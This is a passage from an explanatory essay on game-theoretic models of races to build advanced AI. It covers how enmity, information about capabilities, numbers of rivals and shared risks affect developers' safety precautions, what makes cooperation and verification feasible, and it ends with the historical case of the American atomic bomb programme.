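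With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the trailing team's is 0.2. If the leader went above 0.4, the trailing team would have the higher score. The trailing team could win by lowering its safety level to just below 0.2, but winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, while losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So the leader wins, and its AI causes a disaster 60 percent of the time.

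Both teams would be better off if both took every precaution. The leader would still finish first, and the result would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to its rival, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the trailing team would then gain by cutting its precautions, so neither can rely on the other.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* equal teams. The gain, ε*es*/µ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = µ/(*en*).

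In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *c* then chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so more capable teams are safer. In both cases *s* again cannot exceed 1.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
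| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that doesn't know how strong it is has no special reason to take risks. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones cut precautions to compensate. When they also know each other's, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader's advantage is too small to allow for caution.

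When skill matters a great deal, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, because it leads to a dangerous race whenever the two best teams are close in skill. With private knowledge, a reckless team wins only if every team happens to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that total ignorance fairly described 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Companies in 2026 publish test results for each new model, so the description no longer fits well, though each company still knows more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's.

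Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the effect of information also depends on luck. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring team a chance of winning that depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 model.

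More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the order reverses at an *m* of about 6. A team that finds out it is far behind stops taking risks, while a team that finds out it is close takes more. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small advantage is worth. They conclude that openness helps early in a field's development, when progress depends largely on luck, and becomes dangerous near the end. The finding about ignorance is more robust, since they prove that not knowing one's own capability is always at least as safe as knowing it privately.

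### Rivals, enmity and skill

Extra teams raise the danger in two ways. If no team knows any team's capability, each is less likely to win when there are more teams, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous, while a small cut in safety still advances it as much as before. If capabilities are public, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. The average gap with *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five.

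Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams over splitting them, since a split helps only in unusual conditions and only if the new teams don't know each other's strength.

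Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace fixed capabilities with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. They too find that spreading the industry's resources over more firms raises the danger, because more of the total goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose from it rather than gain, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

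More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because firms can then spend more on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous if the number is above it. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and safer in one with many.

Enmity has the most consistent effect. In the example of the leader and its pursuer, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2. If enmity is no larger than the gap between them, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

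If losing is not too bad, self-interest may be enough to stop a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing, which is safe 85 percent of the time, and a moratorium, which is always safe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. Suppose the countries are equally strong and a catastrophe is worth 0. If *W* is 0.3 and both keep to the moratorium, each can expect 0.85. A country that raced instead could expect at most 0.85, even if racing guaranteed that it would win. If *W* is 1, each can expect only 0.5 under the moratorium, and a country does better by racing if that raises its chance of winning above 59 percent.

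Danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, as in the rows with a µ of 4, because the gaps between teams are then large compared with anything a team could gain by being careless. Armstrong and colleagues note that the technology mostly determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. The best they can suggest is to steer research towards approaches in which teams gain little by being careless.

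### Races with more than one finish line

In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, and the race ends when one team wins. Real projects can wait, learn, release a weaker system or stop partway, and including these options in the model changes some of its conclusions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that masters the technology before anyone deploys it successfully can use it without risk, so waiting has some value.

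In this model, a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is somewhat behind may see an early, dangerous deployment as its only chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more cautious. This happens when enmity is high and the trailing state's cruder technology has a reasonable chance of working. If enmity is moderate or the cruder technology seldom works, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. But in the 2013 model with public information, a tie is always the most dangerous position.

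Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. When the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 17 percent each time a state deploys it, the trailing state can hold back. Below that level, both states deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from just above the threshold to just below it therefore increases the overall danger. Further improvements reduce the danger again, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version at every stage.

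A race may also have several dangerous moments, with the loser running risky tests of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each team then suffers less from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and nobody knows any team's capability, then each team's safety level falls to 55 percent of what it would have been if only the winner's precautions counted, unless that level was already at the maximum.

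The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps, each of which earns a small benefit, with a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. Developers imitate whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which behaviour spreads.

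When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else. If everyone is unsafe, developers reach it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so they would all do better being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. Against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Before accounting for speed and risk, an unsafe developer therefore gets three times as much on average as a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only above a higher level of risk, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

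If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would be better off safe, but imitation makes them all unsafe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78 percent, fear of failure is enough to keep developers safe. Below 33 percent, they argue that regulation would do harm by slowing down a worthwhile technology. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the average benefit to developers. People outside the race who would suffer from a disaster would judge a 30 percent chance of one very differently.

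When the prize is far off, the steady income from each step matters more, and safe developers usually do better. A belief that AGI is close can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is false.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms develop a technology that earns money throughout, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm continues while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster might strike. In one example, better technology alone makes profits grow at a rate of 0.3. If the firms share the market equally whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the better system takes a larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. Competition leads the firms to accept more danger, but only up to a limit, because a firm that sees its rival stop no longer has enough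 reason to continue. If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace. Danger arises only when the best system gets ahead of the safety research. In one example, greater danger leads to more restraint. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, they will not keep to the safe pace permanently. If one firm races regardless, slowing down reduces the other's profit growth by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a hazard above 1 is enough to rule out permanent racing by both.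 Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves, and some may even deploy too late.

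### When safety costs less speed

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the trailing team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could keep a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, or 0.8 in the earlier example instead of 0.4. Yudkowsky's ten-to-one estimate of the labour involved implies that safety slows a project only a little.

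Some precautions may not slow a project down at all, because customers want them or because they make a system easier to build on. Suppose this is true of the first 0.5 of safety. Neither team then gains by going below 0.5, and the leader can use its whole lead of 0.2 for further precautions, which brings it to 0.7. The race still weakens the precautions that take time, but not the others. How much of the safety work needed for AGI can be done without losing speed depends on the technology, and can't be derived from the models.

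### Who suffers from a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from the same assumption that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. If a rival is about to deploy a dangerous AI, a project that waits faces the same catastrophe as one that deploys first, but has no chance of the prize. Because the loss is the same either way, its size does not affect the choice.

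The risk of a shared catastrophe cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever deploys. In the 2013 model, a team that overtakes the leader by taking fewer precautions makes a disaster more likely, which is why the trailing team in the example lowers its precautions only to 0.2 instead of dropping them all. The shared risk still deters a project that thinks its rival would be more careful, but not one that thinks everyone else is at least as dangerous as it is.

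If a disaster harms only the project that causes it, racing becomes less attractive. Suppose the trailing team gets 0.5 by waiting, whether the leader succeeds or fails. It then undercuts the leader only if it can win with a safety level above 0.5, so the leader can raise its own safety level to 0.7 instead of 0.4 without being undercut.

The pressure to race remains, however. Stafford and colleagues find that both of their main results still hold with private risks, although preventing a rival's disaster is no longer a motive for states to act early. In Gan's model, impatience for profit and the contest for leadership would still give firms reasons to race even if each firm bore all the harm it caused.

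Projects may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies do. In their model, a state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and its more cautious rival responds by taking fewer as well.

### Teams that misjudge the danger

Most of these models assume that each project behaves like one person who knows the odds. The example shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose the trailing team believes every AI is half as likely to cause a disaster as it really is. It then thinks it would have a 50 percent chance of success if it dropped all its precautions, and that the leader, at a safety level of 0.4, has a 70 percent chance. Losing is then worth 0.35 to the trailing team, so winning without precautions looks better.

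The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, where even a totally reckless rival cannot overtake it. This raises the true chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent, even though the leader judges the danger correctly and still wins. Hanson's worry about the most biased project leader therefore applies even if that person's project never finishes first.

Developers can face pressure to cut corners even if they don't calculate carefully. In Han and colleagues' model, they only copy what seems to work, and they still end up unsafe between the two thresholds. People inside one company can also disagree about how much safety to trade for speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. It treats the resignations as evidence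 that companies make this trade, but they are also evidence of disagreement within a company.

Experiments suggest how people depart from the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players responded to their opponent's actions, whether they were ahead or behind, and how the first round had gone. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered predictions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar race and found that their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. In both games, recklessness endangers only the reckless player's own winnings, so the experiments don't show how people would behave if one player's accident could ruin everyone.

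## Conditions for cooperation in theory

None of the projects in those models could make a binding promise. Whether promises would help depends on what each project would do if it expected its rival to keep a promise. Game theory distinguishes two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

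### How beliefs about danger change the game

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a recent essay that people are too quick to treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country believes that its own superintelligence would carry a 50 percent chance of human extinction and that its rival's would carry a 60 percent chance. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10 percent.

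To turn these beliefs into payoffs, suppose each country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a world where they share influence at 70, and extinction at 0. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, and racing alone is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Holding back while the rival races is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both race and each is equally likely to finish first, racing is worth the average of 50 and 16, or 33.

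| High danger: a country's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 63 | 16 |
| It races | 50 | 33 |

This is an assurance game, in which a country does better by doing what it expects the others to do, whether that is holding back or racing.

Now suppose both countries believe each of these dangers is only a fifth as large, so the chances of extinction are 10, 12 and 2 percent. They value the possible worlds as before.

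| Low danger: a country's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 69 | 35 |
| It races | 90 | 63 |

Each country now does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma only because they are less afraid. If the three dangers shrink in proportion, the dilemma begins when each country's estimate of the danger from its own AI falls to about 35 percent.

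A country that sees no danger values mutual restraint and mutual racing equally, at 70, so it gains nothing from an agreement. Carlsmith warns that some governments or companies may think this way and would race whatever anyone else did. One such country is enough to start a race between two, because a country that fears the danger gets 33 by racing and only 16 by holding back when its rival is certain to race.

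Greater danger can also remove the reason to race. The high-danger table assumes that only the winner's AI matters. If both countries finish their AIs and the two fail independently, humanity survives 20 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Mutual racing is then worth about 14, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival races.

In an assurance game, a prediction about the rival can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its rival will never stop gives the rival a reason not to stop. Carlsmith therefore thinks credible signs of willingness to hold back have some value even before there is a treaty.

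### Restraint over many rounds

Projects that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later. Suppose that in each round a project gets 3 if both are restrained, 1 if both race, and 4 if it cheats while the other keeps its word. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. But suppose each project stays restrained until it sees the other cheat, and then races for good. If the chance of another round is always δ, permanent restraint is worth

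3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A cheater gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

If cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the cheater collects 4 in each before its rival responds. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76. If each round lasts a month and detection takes a year, δ must be at least about 0.91.

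In this condition, δ⁴ is the chance that the race will still be going when the rival responds. With these payoffs, a project gains nothing by cheating if that chance is at least one in three. The chance is lower when the race is closer to its end or cheating takes longer to detect. The effect of slow detection fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms have more trouble sustaining restraint when they can hide their latest capabilities.

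Cheating is also more rewarding when the finish line is near, since it may win the whole race. If the payoff for cheating rises from 4 to 6, the chance that the race outlasts detection has to be at least three in five, instead of one in three, to sustain cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, both sides cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe a version of this problem in which a state secretly sets off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of AI self-improvement, and becomes strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

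This unravelling does not happen in an assurance game, because neither side wants to cheat in the last round if it expects the other to hold back. Restraint can therefore survive without any threat of punishment. Near the end of a race, shared fear of a disaster may support an agreement better than the threat of retaliation does.

If retaliation is permanent, one misunderstanding can end cooperation for good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) recommends some forgiveness for this reason. But a milder punishment deters less, so it works only if the race is likely to go on for longer.

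### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, count a company as cooperating if it keeps its spending on safety, security and social impact above an acceptable level. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete on everything else. The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning how likely a company thinks its rival is to cooperate, and the other four are changes to the payoffs.

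In the high-danger table, a country that gives its rival a probability *p* of holding back should hold back too if

63*p* + 16(1 − *p*) > 50*p* + 33(1 − *p*),

or if *p* is above about 57 percent. Moving any one payoff by ten points in the helpful direction lowers the trust it needs.

| Factor | What changes | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* rises | 57%, but easier to reach |
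| Shared upside | Mutual restraint becomes more valuable | 63 becomes 73 | 42.5% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone becomes less costly | 16 becomes 26 | 35% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone becomes less rewarding | 50 becomes 40 | 42.5% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing becomes worse | 33 becomes 23 | 35% |

Trust alone cannot produce cooperation in the low-danger game, because a country does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Cooperation therefore requires a change in the payoffs. A penalty worth 22 for racing alone would be just enough to turn the game into an assurance game.

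Askell and colleagues connect the factors to ordinary pressures on companies. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the shared upside and reduce exposure, while fines and lawsuits reduce the advantage of cutting corners. A close race increases that advantage, and hostility between companies makes each one lose more if it alone holds back. The factors also reinforce each other, because a company has more reason to trust a rival when it sees that the rival gains more from cooperating.

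Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety, partly because regulators, courts and customers make them bear much of the cost of a dangerous product. Askell and colleagues expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

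The analysis also makes cheating look clearer than it often is. Companies can invest in safety to different degrees, and one may neglect it without meaning to. If an agreement doesn't specify exactly how much investment is enough, a rival cannot tell whether to retaliate.

### How many have to cooperate

The tables have two players, but an agreement may need many more. In the 2008 chapter that introduced the first-mover effect, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a local strategy needs only one group to succeed. He thought that speeding up a good technology is usually local, that slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and that stopping one altogether tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He noted that raising a hundred million dollars is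 hard but much easier than changing politics across the world.

The strategy that can work depends on how much damage one defector can do. If well-behaved AIs can contain an occasional bad one, it is enough for most projects to be careful. Yudkowsky thought laws might help in that case, for instance by requiring researchers to report their safety strategies. But if a single bad AI can destroy humanity despite the good ones, and nobody can stop people from building more AIs, a majority is not enough. Yudkowsky compared building more AIs in that situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He considered this case unlikely and planned mainly for the "local" case, in which the first AI has to be Friendly and can then protect everyone from later ones.

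A local strategy needs no agreement, but it requires a careful group to win the race. It is therefore open to all the objections that Legg, Fox and Sotala raised about speed. An agreement avoids that problem but needs more participants.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) was an early examination of the option of agreement. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing failed efforts to stop nuclear proliferation. Shulman looked at how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. In 2011 he and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control.

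The gains from cooperation are larger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because deterrence makes one more nuclear power tolerable, whereas merely developing a self-improving AI could endanger everyone. A short lead also matters more. If AI greatly speeds up research, the leader might be able to safely disarm a rival only a few months behind, even one with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong saw it, requires only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. The two suggested that early AI systems might eventually help if they gave some powers a decisive advantage, and those powers then enforced safety rules on everyone instead of relying on a broad agreement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public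 Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also mention the option, if coordination is about to fail, of favouring a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world.

A less drastic approach is to begin by coordinating a smaller group. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which models cooperation as behaviour that spreads or dies out in a population of developers, suggests trying this. A small group can't stop an outsider from building AGI first, but it could still address most of the danger if only its members have enough computing power to build it.

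### Tools that change the incentives

A unilateral commitment to hold back leaves a project exposed. In the low-danger table, a country that makes one gets 35 if its rival races. If each country instead commits to hold back only if the other does, neither can race alone. They then effectively choose between both holding back, for 69 each, and both racing, for 63 each, so even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race.

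Conditional promises are circular, because each side has to know what the other will do before it can decide. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) study a version of this problem in which computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code. A program can look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate even if their code is different, whereas earlier solutions needed programs that were identical or nearly so. Companies and governments cannot read each other's intentions, so they need inspections, which reveal much less. They also need to agree on a date to stop, because if each side promises only to stop if the other does, both can keep their promises without stopping.

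Sharing the winner's gains changes the payoffs directly. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing for AGI, with the winner able to impose its values on the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and the welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning an outcome it values at 100 and gets 0 if it loses, so the race is worth 50 to each. Any compromise that both sides value above 50 is better than racing, even if racing is safe. If racing has a 20 percent chance of destroying everything, it is worth only 40 to each side, and any compromise that both value above 40 is better.

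Suppose the two countries in the low-danger game agree that whoever wins will share influence equally, so every outcome in which the world survives is worth 70 to each. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 instead of 90, while mutual restraint is still worth 69. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does better by holding back if it is at least about 11 percent confident that its rival will too.

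Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could plausibly raise economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude, so there should be plenty to share. But a winner powerful enough to make everyone rich may also be able to break its promise to share without being punished. Hanson's suggestion that rivals buy shares in each other has the same weakness if the winner no longer has to obey courts. An agreement to share the gains works best if the rivals already share control before anyone wins.

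Merging projects ends the race between them and removes the need for each to inspect the other from outside. But the leading project gives up its lead, and the merger concentrates power in whoever directs the combined project. Carlsmith considers this concentration the most serious way that restraint could do more harm than good.

Projects can also share safety methods while continuing to compete. This helps if a careless project would use methods it would not have paid to develop. Carlsmith lists such research among the things a company could still offer if it dropped out of the race. He notes that sharing this research may reveal secrets about how a company builds its models, but thinks this problem is manageable.

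Sharing safety methods may encourage racing, and the two tables show how. Suppose both countries in the high-danger game are holding back, with a 10 percent chance of extinction. New methods then reduce every danger to three-fifths of its former level. If only one country races, it now gets 70, compared with 66 if both hold back. Both therefore race, and the chance of extinction rises to about 33 percent. Stafford and colleagues' model of two states has a similar threshold, at which safer technology leads to more danger overall.

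The objection is weaker if the methods are very good or if the countries would have raced anyway. Methods that cut every danger to a fifth would also end restraint in this example, but the chance of extinction would be about 11 percent, almost the same as before. If the countries were already racing, the same methods would reduce the chance of extinction from 55 percent to 11 percent. Sharing the methods is risky mainly when it weakens an existing agreement and the methods are only moderately effective. Projects could reduce that risk by making further restraint a condition of receiving the methods.

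Outside verification supports most of these tools. It limits how long cheating can stay hidden, which matters a great deal in the repeated game, and it gives honest projects a way to earn trust. Askell and colleagues compare two American industry self-regulation schemes. Observers generally consider the nuclear power industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

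### Whether anyone can enforce safety standards

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into independent parts. Programmers who understand modularity would try to achieve it without the law, and the others would write code that only looked modular. Inspectors might confirm that an AI had certain design features, but not that its programmers had avoided fooling themselves while teaching it.

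He expected legislators to prefer simple rules that sounded absolute, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but thought they would not work. A review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it might do harm by imposing its ideas on the others. That condition is easy to meet if one of the leading projects is careless.

Yudkowsky objected instead that a ban would drive AI projects out of public view and give the advantage to countries or groups that ignored it, which would probably care less about Friendliness. He challenged anyone who believed in a worldwide ban to try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the problem and support for careful projects, which can do some good without first winning political power.

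Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, rejected this trust in researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that history shows the danger of relying on anyone's good intentions. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on researchers' desktops. He thought companies would build AIs to seek profit and governments would build them to seek power, whatever the researchers wanted. He argued that only a strong public movement could force them to serve everyone, through regulation and an agency that monitored AI development.

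Yudkowsky (2003) replied that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and that the danger is people doing it by accident. He argued that an organisation that tried to build an AI devoted to its own profit would probably lose control of it. He thought Hibbard was assuming that officials could tell from an AI's design what its morality was and whether it was safe. He also said that no guidelines he could write would protect a project whose researchers did not already understand the problem well enough to write them themselves. He believed that people who deeply understood the prisoner's dilemma could nearly always find a way to cooperate when their interests conflicted, and that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would have that understanding.

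Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky's point about inspection still holds, since developers mostly cannot see why their own models do what they do. But his argument applies mainly to laws that try to certify an AI as Friendly. A regulator can check whether a company ran a required test or exceeded a limit on computing power without knowing whether its AI has the right goals. Such rules can't guarantee safety, but they can delay all projects alike. The builders of a Friendly AI would understand cooperation, but that doesn't help much because the race also includes people who could not build one.

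### What restraint between countries would require

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about rules within a single country, but he thinks they have a better chance than international ones. A neutral regulator can examine a company's safety case (a detailed argument that its next system is safe enough) without building AI itself or passing the company's secrets to competitors. Countries have no comparable authority above them.

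Computing power offers some leverage because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and large data centres are hard to hide. Verification therefore looks more practical than it did to Shulman and Armstrong in 2011. If a country expelled its inspectors, others might still be able to attack its data centres, and Carlsmith mentions the idea of deliberately building approved ones where they would be vulnerable to attack.

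Secret research on algorithms is a harder problem. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people could run experiments, or faster if AI did the research. Reliably detecting such projects would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

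An agreement also has to specify when development may continue. If an American company had to show its safety case to an international body, the US government would probably assume that the company's secrets would reach China and help any hidden project there. Countries could share their secrets, but then the leader would lose its advantage. They could instead agree to stop without any procedure for restarting, which Carlsmith considers a serious weakness. Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states, either because only the democracies obey the rules or because a pause gives the authoritarian states time to catch up.

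If safe superintelligence would save lives, even a perfectly enforced pause would mean some people die who could have been saved. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. If superintelligence would end both risks, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

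## Past technology races and simulated AI races

In an assurance game, a country races only if it expects its rival to race. American scientists twice urged their country to race for a decisive weapon because they expected a rival to do the same, first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union. Both times the rival decided not to race, and the Americans took years to find out. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents the two cases as a warning to people who think they are in a race to AGI.

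### The German atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. German scientists seemed to be ahead, and Szilard expected Hitler to use a bomb for conquest, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

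Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. American physicists had the same fear, but their calculations convinced them it would not happen. They achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942, so they did most of their work after Germany had dropped out.

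In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg read captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, heard from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and he kept his reasons from colleagues because he had been threatened with deportation.

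A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that some stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

Belfield thinks the scientists' mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since Congress was unlikely to fund such a project in peacetime. He speculates, though nobody can test this, that international control would have been more likely to succeed if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. Another commenter objected that the scientists were right to act on what they knew, because a German monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the effort.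 Belfield agrees that the decision was defensible at the start. The case against the scientists is much stronger for late 1944, when they knew that the original reason for the project no longer applied.

### The missile gap

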